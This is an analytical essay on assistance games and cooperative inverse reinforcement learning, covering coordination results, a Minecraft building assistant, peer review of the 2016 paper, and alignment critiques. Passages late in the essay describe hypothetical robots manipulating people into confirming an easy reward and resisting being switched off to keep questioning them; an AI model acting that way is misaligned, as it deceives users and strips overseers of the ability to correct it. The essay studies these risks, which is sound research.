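Lazarski and Fisac's partners reach the same code because both reason from the same expert. Partners without a common starting point have to learn a code by playing. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, the human's preference can change from round to round. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are already about 31 billion possible pairs of policies.

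They made the search manageable by treating the assistant's replies as a repertoire. Once each human action has a reply, the human can pick whichever combination of action and reply suits the current preference. A new combination adds less when the repertoire already contains good ones. Efficient algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best possible total. The paper's guarantee comes from this result.

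The human's algorithm rarely changes its code, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when the code changes. The pair's total shortfall from the 63 per cent mark grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so playing 16 times as many rounds halves the average shortfall per round. If the players start with a shared way to encode the assistant's policy in a series of human actions, the total shortfall grows only as about the square root of T, and playing 16 times as many rounds cuts the average to a quarter.

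Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 63 per cent in every game unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which few complexity theorists expect. This limit applies to the worst case, so particular games may be much easier.

This problem doesn't arise in IRL, because the demonstrator isn't learning anything. But the assistant here also sees the reward after every round, whereas in the 2016 game the robot's policy can't depend on rewards. The assistant can therefore learn by trial and error which replies work, without inferring what the human wants.

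### Building houses in Minecraft

Until 2025, the games that researchers could solve had few possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house from blocks in a version of the video game Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1. The assistant can start with jobs that need little knowledge of the plan, such as digging foundations, and learn the details as it goes.

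A standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly helped. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues instead adapted AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. This search requires the reward for each move and the other player's next action, and neither is available to the assistant. They therefore trained a neural network to predict the block that belongs in each position and the human's next action, and used those predictions in the search.

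They also needed a simulated human to train with. Models that only maximised reward predicted real people badly and built far too fast, finishing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for people. Models trained by behavioural cloning on 18 recorded sessions predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, apparently because of compounding error. The best model combined cloning with planning and built at about the same speed as people.

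With this simulated human, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and saved the human about 65 actions out of 245. An assistant trained by copying built about 3 per cent and saved about 4. It had first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions, then to imitate a human expert from only nine sessions of the expert helping. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well copying would work with much more data.

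Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how the new assistant responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

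*AssistanceZero* describes its problem in the terms of the 2016 game, but the simulated human's policy stays fixed while the assistant trains. The assistant therefore learns a best response by solving a POMDP. Fern and colleagues' assistant did the same with at most a few dozen goals, and Laidlaw and colleagues name both that work and the 2016 game as origins of assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues' results are good evidence that acting under uncertainty about the goal can work at a large scale, but their experiments don't test whether human and robot gain from planning for each other.

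An assistant can sometimes help a person without inferring their goal. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the assistant tries to increase how much the human's actions affect what happens next. This method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic tests and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

### What robots learn from in practice

Behavioural cloning is still one of the most popular ways to train robots and is much more established than the cooperative game. Inferring a person's goal is also well established in research on robots that work with people. Lazarski and Fisac describe IRL as the mainstream approach in that field and full assistance games as too slow to solve while a robot is running. These accounts don't measure how many robots use each method, but they leave little doubt that assistance games are still mainly a research subject.

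The published applications are also narrow. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have used assistance games "almost exclusively for humans teaching robots". They reversed the roles and built a coach for people learning to race drones in a simulator. The coach mixes its own commands with the learner's and has to decide when to help and when to let the learner fail.

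Like the robot in the 2016 game, the coach has a belief about something only the human's behaviour reveals, but here it is the learner's skill. The learner and the coach also have different rewards. The learner may be happy to rely on the coach for a better lap, while the coach aims to make the learner better at flying alone. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes with this coach cut lap times by 27.9 per cent on average, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 per cent for two other coaching methods.

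Wang and colleagues trained the coach by making the learner part of the environment and solving the resulting POMDP, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their builder. The expert pilot behind the coach's commands was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is reasonable for racing because an engineer can write down much of the reward, such as finishing the lap quickly without crashing.

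Developers usually train AI assistants such as chatbots by also starting with copying, first large amounts of human text and then good answers. They next fit a reward function to people's ratings and train the assistant to earn that reward. This step resembles IRL because it learns a reward from human judgements, but it treats the raters as a source of feedback, not as players. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing it with an assistance game in which each message is an action and the assistant isn't told the user's task. For a coding assistant, the task could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

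## Was the cooperative game a new problem?

NIPS published four anonymous reviews of the submission by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and the reviewers disagreed about its novelty. Reviewer 1 classed it as learning from demonstration and thought it seemed novel, but wanted an experiment with real data. Reviewer 2 liked the general framework, which covers both IRL and optimal teaching, but found the theoretical results "quite straightforward". Reviewer 3 called the model novel but the theory not particularly deep, and thought the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was. Reviewer 4 doubted the whole contribution, both its novelty and its technical quality.

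The reviews are weak evidence about who first posed the problem. All four reviewers rated their confidence at the same middling level, and none named an earlier paper that had posed it. Reviewer 4's detailed complaints were about assumptions and proofs. The proof of Theorem 1 has the two players reproduce a coordinator's decisions, and Reviewer 4 objected that the robot can't do this because the coordinator's instructions include a rule for the human. That would have been a serious flaw if correct, but the robot only has to follow its own part of the instructions. Later researchers have continued to use the result.

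No critic seems to have accused the four authors in print of giving robot learning a new name, though Reviewer 4 comes closest. The case for relabelling therefore has to be built mainly from what the game shares with earlier models and how its authors later described it. The strength of that case depends on what "new" means. The game could be new because the mathematical problem or its solutions differ from earlier ones, because no one had posed the problem before, or because it lets people ask questions they couldn't ask before, even if its parts are familiar.

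### The problem on paper

The solution to an IRL problem is a reward function, while the solution to a cooperative game is a pair of policies, and finding one does not provide the other. A robot that knows the human's reward exactly still has to work out how to help, and the best pair of policies may leave the robot permanently unsure of the reward, as in the paperclip example.

Reviewer 3 asked how the analysis would have changed if Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used IRL alone. They could not have worked out when the human should give up a little reward to inform the robot, as in the paperclip example, because an IRL problem treats the human's action as data and leaves only the question of what to conclude from it.

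Hadfield-Menell gave a broader example on AXRP. Under IRL, he said, people can't use language to describe their goals to a machine, only to show it how they would like it to talk. If someone says "no sugar" while making coffee, a machine that treats this as expert behaviour learns that coffee-making includes saying "no sugar". To take the remark as an instruction, the machine has to assume the person spoke to influence what it does next.

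In the same interview, though, Hadfield-Menell said that the robot in the game is solving "the same, or at least a very similar problem" to IRL. Given a model of how the human behaves for each θ, the robot's belief update is just Bayesian IRL.

The game isn't a new kind of mathematical object either. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, who include Russell, list team decision theory among the fields related to assistance games, with references going back to 1962. Team theorists study people who have different information and a common payoff. They would see θ as a fact about the world that one member of the team knows and another doesn't. The 2016 paper's distinctive choice was to make that hidden fact the human's own reward, which made the problem different from anything in IRL.

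Reviewer 2 doubted that the prior P₀ belonged to both players. Since the human already knows θ, the reviewer suggested reading P₀ as only the robot's initial belief. This would change more than the wording, because a human teaching the robot needs to know that belief. In the block-building task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the IRL robot's initial belief determines whether the ordinary move gets the human the wide shape, so a human who doesn't know that belief can't tell whether the move will be enough.

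### When teaching changes the answer

According to Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper, expert demonstration is sometimes the wrong thing to show an IRL robot. The proof is the paperclip example, in which the human and the robot have different options. Reviewer 1 asked whether this difference was the reason for the result, and whether the result would still hold if they had the same body.

In that example, the result disappears. Suppose the robot, like the human, can make only two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. If it expects an expert, its best reply is to copy what it sees:

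| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 2 staples | 4(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 1 of each | 2 |
| 2 paperclips | 2 paperclips | 4θ |

The human should switch from one of each to two paperclips where 4θ = 2, or θ = 0.5. An expert who ignores the robot switches at the same point. The same is true of staples by symmetry, so the range where the human used to depart from expert behaviour, from 41/92 to 51/92, shrinks to a single value.

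Whenever each player moves once, both have the same options and rewards, and the expert makes no mistakes, the robot can copy the expert's action without knowing the true value of θ. Several values may lead the expert to that action, but it is the best action for all of them. Both players then get the highest possible reward, so teaching can't improve the result.

A faster robot doesn't change this. If it could make 90 staples, 45 of each or 90 paperclips, the switch would still come at θ = 0.5, where 92θ = 1 + 45. In the original example the robot can make 50 of each, so it makes ten more items by splitting its effort, while the human gains none by doing the same. A human who slightly prefers staples therefore wants the robot to split its effort, which they wouldn't do themselves, and has to find a way to tell it.

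Yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 grid experiment had no such difference between the players. The human steered the robot itself, with the same moves, and teaching still helped a great deal. The difference was in the starting point, since the demonstrations always began in the middle of the grid, whereas the robot might later start beside something the expert had never gone near.

A corridor of five squares shows the effect. Square A, at the left end, is worth 1 per step. Square B, at the right end, is worth either 0.9 or nothing, and the robot thinks these equally likely. The human starts in the middle, has ten steps, and collects the value of whichever square each step ends on. An expert walks to A whatever B is worth, arrives on the second step and collects 9, so the robot learns nothing about B's value.

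Now the robot starts at B with ten steps. Staying there is worth either 9 or 0, an average of 4.5, while walking to A is worth 7, so it walks. If B was in fact worth 0.9 a step, the human's 9 and the robot's 7 add up to 16. A human who knew the robot would leave would go to B and stay there. That earns the human only 8.1, but a robot that allows for some human error will conclude that B must be worth something, because hardly anyone would spend ten steps on a worthless square. The robot then stays and collects 9, for a total of 17.1. If the robot had started in the middle like the human, it could have learned everything it needed from the expert's walk to A, and a visit to B would have wasted 0.9.

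Reviewer 2 asked whether the experimental result might come from allowing only one demonstration, and the corridor example suggests that it partly does. A flawless expert who starts again from the middle will walk to A again, so the robot learns nothing new. But an expert who starts at B will stay if B is worth 0.9 and leave if it isn't, so the robot learns which is true without any loss of reward. Choosing the starting square is the kind of teaching that Cakmak and Lopes had studied in 2012. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their teacher with an expert who always started from the same place, so their figures don't show how much of the advantage would remain against an expert with several well-chosen starts.

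*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* supplies another case in which both players have the same moves and IRL still falls short. Lazarski and Fisac trace the trouble to overlap between goals. Suppose an action is best under two goals, one of which has k equally good actions and the other m. If b is the robot's initial probability for the first goal, a robot that expects a perfect expert ends up, after seeing the action, with

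mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

This is always below 1. When k and m are equal, it equals b, so the robot has learned nothing, as in the corridor. Here the players have the same bodies but different jobs, because the human's block changes which blocks are still missing.

Teaching can help even when the expert and the robot have the same kind of body, provided the expert's best action doesn't show the robot something it will need to know. When the robot repeats the expert's task in the expert's own situation, that action shows everything important, and the game leads to the same behaviour as IRL. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee covers this case, and the criticism that the game only relabels IRL is fair here. It is much less fair when the robot starts somewhere else or does a different part of the job.

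Even then, most of the difference may come from how the human behaves. In the cooking experiments by Malik and colleagues, the human-robot pair was far more successful when the simulated human taught, but replacing an IRL robot with one designed for the game hardly helped. An engineer could read that as a reason to write better instructions for users rather than change the robot's software.

### Who had posed it before

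Researchers had combined games with IRL well before 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2010 method in which a robot watches several people cooperate, and later methods for working out what players in a competitive game want from the way they play. In all of these the machine watches a game that other people are playing. The nearest forerunner, Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDP, came from research on software assistants, and its resemblance to the 2016 game is close:

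| | Hidden-goal MDP | Cooperative game |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can't see | The user's goal | The human's reward parameter θ |
| Actions | A separate set for each | A separate set for each |
| Payoff | The user's reward, which both pursue | The human's reward, which both pursue |
| The human's policy | Given as part of the problem | Part of the answer |
| Answer | A policy for the assistant | A policy for each player |

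The 2016 paper describes the older model as a special case of the new one in which θ stands for a particular goal state. The older model is slightly more general than this suggests, since Fern and colleagues let a goal affect the reward in any way. They also let the effects of an action depend on the user's goal, partly so that the model can represent simple messages from the user. They assume that the user reacts only to the current state and goal, but call this assumption "not fundamental".

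Fern's model provides no way to work out what the user ought to do, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their claim to novelty on this gap. They write that Fern's model treats the user as part of the environment, and that treating the human as a decision-maker, as theirs does, is crucial to modelling the incentive to teach.

In the paperclip example, suppose an engineer describes the user as an expert who ignores the robot. Solving a hidden-goal model then gives the robot's best reply, and the pair earn 69 on average. If the engineer instead describes a user who makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, the same method gives a reply that raises the average to 69.27. The older model can therefore represent the better arrangement, but nothing in it would lead the engineer to look for that user, whereas solving the cooperative game gives both the user's behavior and the robot's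 reply.

That difference is real, but much of the work since 2016 doesn't use it. Like Fern's assistant, the robot in the off-switch game and the Minecraft assistant respond to a human whose behaviour is fixed in advance.

In the Minecraft work, the human's policy depends only on the state of the world and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this by citing the 2016 paper as showing that some optimal human policy needs nothing else. But the 2016 result also lets the policy depend on the robot's belief. Leaving out the belief simplifies the problem, and it removes what a teacher most needs to know, which is how much the learner has already understood. For example, a person who wants soup can stop signalling and start cooking once the robot has understood what they want.

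The same paper, whose authors include Russell and Dragan, credits both Fern's group and the 2016 authors with introducing assistance games. This is about as close as the record comes to an admission that the game wasn't wholly new. Fern's users were doing their own work, not demonstrating anything, so if somebody had already posed most of the problem, they did so in research on assistance. Critics usually charge that alignment researchers renamed robot learning from demonstration, which gives the credit to the wrong field.

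### Questions that came afterwards

Some of the reviewers' questions make sense only if the human is a player in the game. Reviewers 2 and 3 worried about the use of Nash equilibrium. Reviewer 3 also asked for more about cases with several equilibria, which the paper had left to future work in a footnote.

Researchers have since studied how the two players might learn to coordinate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds even if the human's preferences change from round to round, as long as they don't change in response to earlier play. It therefore doesn't cover a person whose tastes change because of what the assistant has been serving them. They also proved that there are basic limits on learning when preferences can respond to earlier play.

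In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options whose rewards the person can discover only by trying them. This drops one of the strongest assumptions of the 2016 game, that people already know what they want. It also makes the robot's job harder, because the robot must estimate what the person currently believes about the reward instead of estimating the reward itself.

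*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026) is a retrospective on that paper by its first author. The project began in 2017 as a modified version of the cooperative game. The simulated human was one of five simple learning programs, so the robot was again responding to fixed behaviour. Reviewers at a machine learning conference rejected the first version. They asked what anyone should take away from the framework, and some thought the researchers were computing the human's policy as well as the robot's. The paper came out later at a smaller conference on human–robot interaction. According to the post-mortem, hardly anyone in AI safety built on it, and formalisms of this kind were "just not very fruitful".

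That verdict on a whole line of work deserves some weight because it comes from a participant. It fits the way developers came to train chatbots, with no human acting alongside the machine. But it is perhaps too pessimistic about the period since, in which researchers have scaled assistance up to Minecraft and proved the first guarantees about learning to coordinate. A sceptic could reply that the Minecraft work needed only Fern's half of the idea.

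Some new questions also didn't need the game. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (NIPS 2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh called the cooperative game an interesting framework but observed that it deals with a single task and doesn't resolve the old ambiguity of IRL. They split a person's reward into a part that belongs to the task, such as parking the car, and a part the person brings to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The machine knows the first part and has to learn the second.

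If the machine can choose the tasks, it can learn this second part by repeatedly halving the range in which each state's hidden value can lie. In each state, the person can stay put for ever or leave for a reference state worth 0. The machine adds a known bonus or penalty to the state and watches what the person chooses. If the person stays, the hidden value plus the adjustment is at least 0, and if they leave, it is at most 0. Each choice halves the range, and one task can do this for all the states at once. If the values are known to lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks narrow each one to within about 0.016. If the machine can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues prove that it will still make only a limited number of serious mistakes, with a limit that grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

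The person in this work demonstrates optimally and never tries to teach. Amin and colleagues nevertheless present the work as a contribution to AI safety, in particular to the problem of misspecified rewards. They had a link to Russell's Center, since Singh was one of its collaborators when it opened, but their paper shows that IRL could address a worry about alignment without becoming a two-player game.

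### Whether it defines alignment

A reader who accepts that the game was new may still object to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calling it a formal definition of the value alignment problem, suspecting that they had relabelled a robotics problem in grander language. Some evidence suggests the reverse, that they wrote up a worry about advanced AI in the vocabulary of robots. The *Post-mortem* says that researchers on the project wrote "robot" instead of "AI" partly because several of them were roboticists, and partly because some academics in the mid-2010s were still "pretty allergic" to the term "AI". That fits what Hadfield-Menell remembers about peer review at the time, though both accounts are recollections from people on one side of the question.

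A stronger objection is that the game does not address the hardest part of alignment, because it assumes that a human's behaviour follows from θ in some known way. Real people are forgetful, inconsistent and easily influenced. Stuart Armstrong argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) that a robot playing the game might therefore manipulate someone into confirming whichever reward was easiest to maximise.

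A commenter called jessicata replied under the post with a small calculation. In it, the robot thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin. Giving it to them is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't. The robot also expects the person to report their taste correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving it is then worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the robot gets the same information either way, so it leaves the person alone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued more generally that a robot has nothing to gain from changing what people say if it treats their preferences as settled before it first acts. The 2016 game meets this condition because chance draws θ at the start.

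Armstrong replied that everything depends on how the robot models people. If it assumes that they are always rational, and someone it has forced to take heroin asks for more, it will conclude that this person really does value heroin after being forced to take it. The two sides were discussing different parts of the model. The game treats what the human wants as constant, which removes the motive for manipulation that Armstrong feared. But it leaves open how those wants lead to behaviour, and a bad enough assumption about that produces much the same conduct from the robot.

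More data may not correct a bad assumption. In jessicata's example, a person who eats apples may like them, or may dislike them and eat them out of some irrationality, and the behaviour is the same. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, a literature survey from Berkeley, notes that there are always degenerate combinations of a reward and a decision process that explain the data perfectly. The cooperative game inherited this ambiguity, which Russell saw in 1998 and which gets worse when the agent is no longer assumed to be competent.

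Another commenter reported that Hadfield-Menell and his 2016 co-authors knew of the problem, and that Hadfield-Menell planned to work on robots that consider hypotheses about a person's psychology and reward together. Armstrong thought the game was a decent step forward, but that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had taken it for a bigger one.

Six years later the argument resumed between MIRI and Russell. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out MIRI's objections, Russell's replies, and answers from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher. One objection is that asking a machine to learn human preferences only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to specify the rule for learning them. Russell answered that, by this reasoning, a programmer who writes a correct algorithm for square roots has done no better than one who guesses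 the answer. Yudkowsky granted that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but denied that anyone has such a rule. A programmer can prove that a square-root algorithm is correct because everyone agrees on what a square root is. Russell's comparison assumes a similar agreement about what it means to learn preferences correctly, and that agreement is missing.

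MIRI's best-known objection is that the robot defers to people only as long as it has no other way to find out what they want. The off-switch result gives a robot a reason to accept correction for as long as it can learn something from the human's choice. Suppose the robot is unsure which of two theories of what people want is right. Acting on either one would achieve an average of 50 points out of a possible 100. Letting people switch it off and go their own way might achieve 80. But if it can resist being switched off, question people until it has nothing left to learn, and only then act, it expects to achieve all 100.

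A robot that ignores its off switch does no harm to what people want if it has learned the right answer. It is dangerous if it has learned from a faulty model of people and is confidently wrong, because that is when they will most want the switch to work. This error can't happen in the 2016 game, where both players receive the human's actual reward and the robot starts from the correct prior, but it can easily happen when someone tries to build a robot that plays the game. MIRI's argument therefore doesn't dispute the mathematics, but it is a reason not to rely on it for safety.

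Astral Codex Ten reports that Russell still expects the machine to let people switch it off, because it would start with a weak prior and become more certain only gradually. A prior that gives every possible reward some weight does not rule out the right one, but it does not protect against a wrong account of how people's rewards lead to their behaviour.

In the blocks example from Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human can always correct the robot designed for the game, but not always the IRL robot. This result favours the game, but it uses a narrower sense of correction than MIRI's. The human can pick any goal on the robot's list, but cannot tell the robot that the list is wrong.

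The remaining complaint is practical. Engineers train modern AI systems by adjusting a network until its outputs score well, and according to Astral Codex Ten, that process has no natural place to insert uncertainty about what people want. (Its real-life example of IRL is the Stanford helicopter of 2006, but the engineers set that helicopter's reward weights by hand.) Russell replied that this is a limitation of deep learning, and that programs such as AlphaZero combine a trained network with old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky accepted the example but pointed out that such programs pursue clearly defined goals in worlds their programmers fully understand.

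The Minecraft assistant of 2025 supports part of what each of them said. It is an AlphaZero-style program that acts under uncertainty about someone else's goal, which shows that such a program can be built. But that goal is a grid of blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate the correct reward for every move in every training house. Nobody can calculate rewards that way for what a person wants from life, or even from an afternoon's work.

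Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, which answers most of this, since the game was never meant as a design. Assistance games can help identify risks and suggest what a good solution would look like, but not how to build one. He didn't think building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would by itself do much to reduce existential risk, because current methods can't track uncertainty as well as a truly advanced system would need to. The 2016 paper is nearly as cautious, since it distinguishes computing the best pair of policies from solving the game.

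This is a good defence against anyone who expected a solution, though the paper's closing hope for machines that provably converge to the right purpose encouraged that expectation. People can still fairly ask whether the definition covers the right cases. Carroll tried to fit the main approaches to alignment into the cooperative game and succeeded with all of them, including learning from people's preferences and debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Plain imitation, or behavioural cloning, also fits, as a game in which the human demonstrates and the robot copies on the assumption that copying will earn a high reward. Reviewer 2 had praised this breadth. It helps in comparing what different methods assume about people, but it also means that fitting a method into the game is very little evidence that the method is any good. Since even behavioural cloning fits, calling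 a project "cooperative IRL" doesn't make it alignment research.

The definition is too narrow in one respect. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that people's actual situation with advanced AI is an assistance game but "not actually cooperative IRL". The real game involves many people whose wants change, and nobody sees the whole state of the world. He called the 2016 game the simplest base case.
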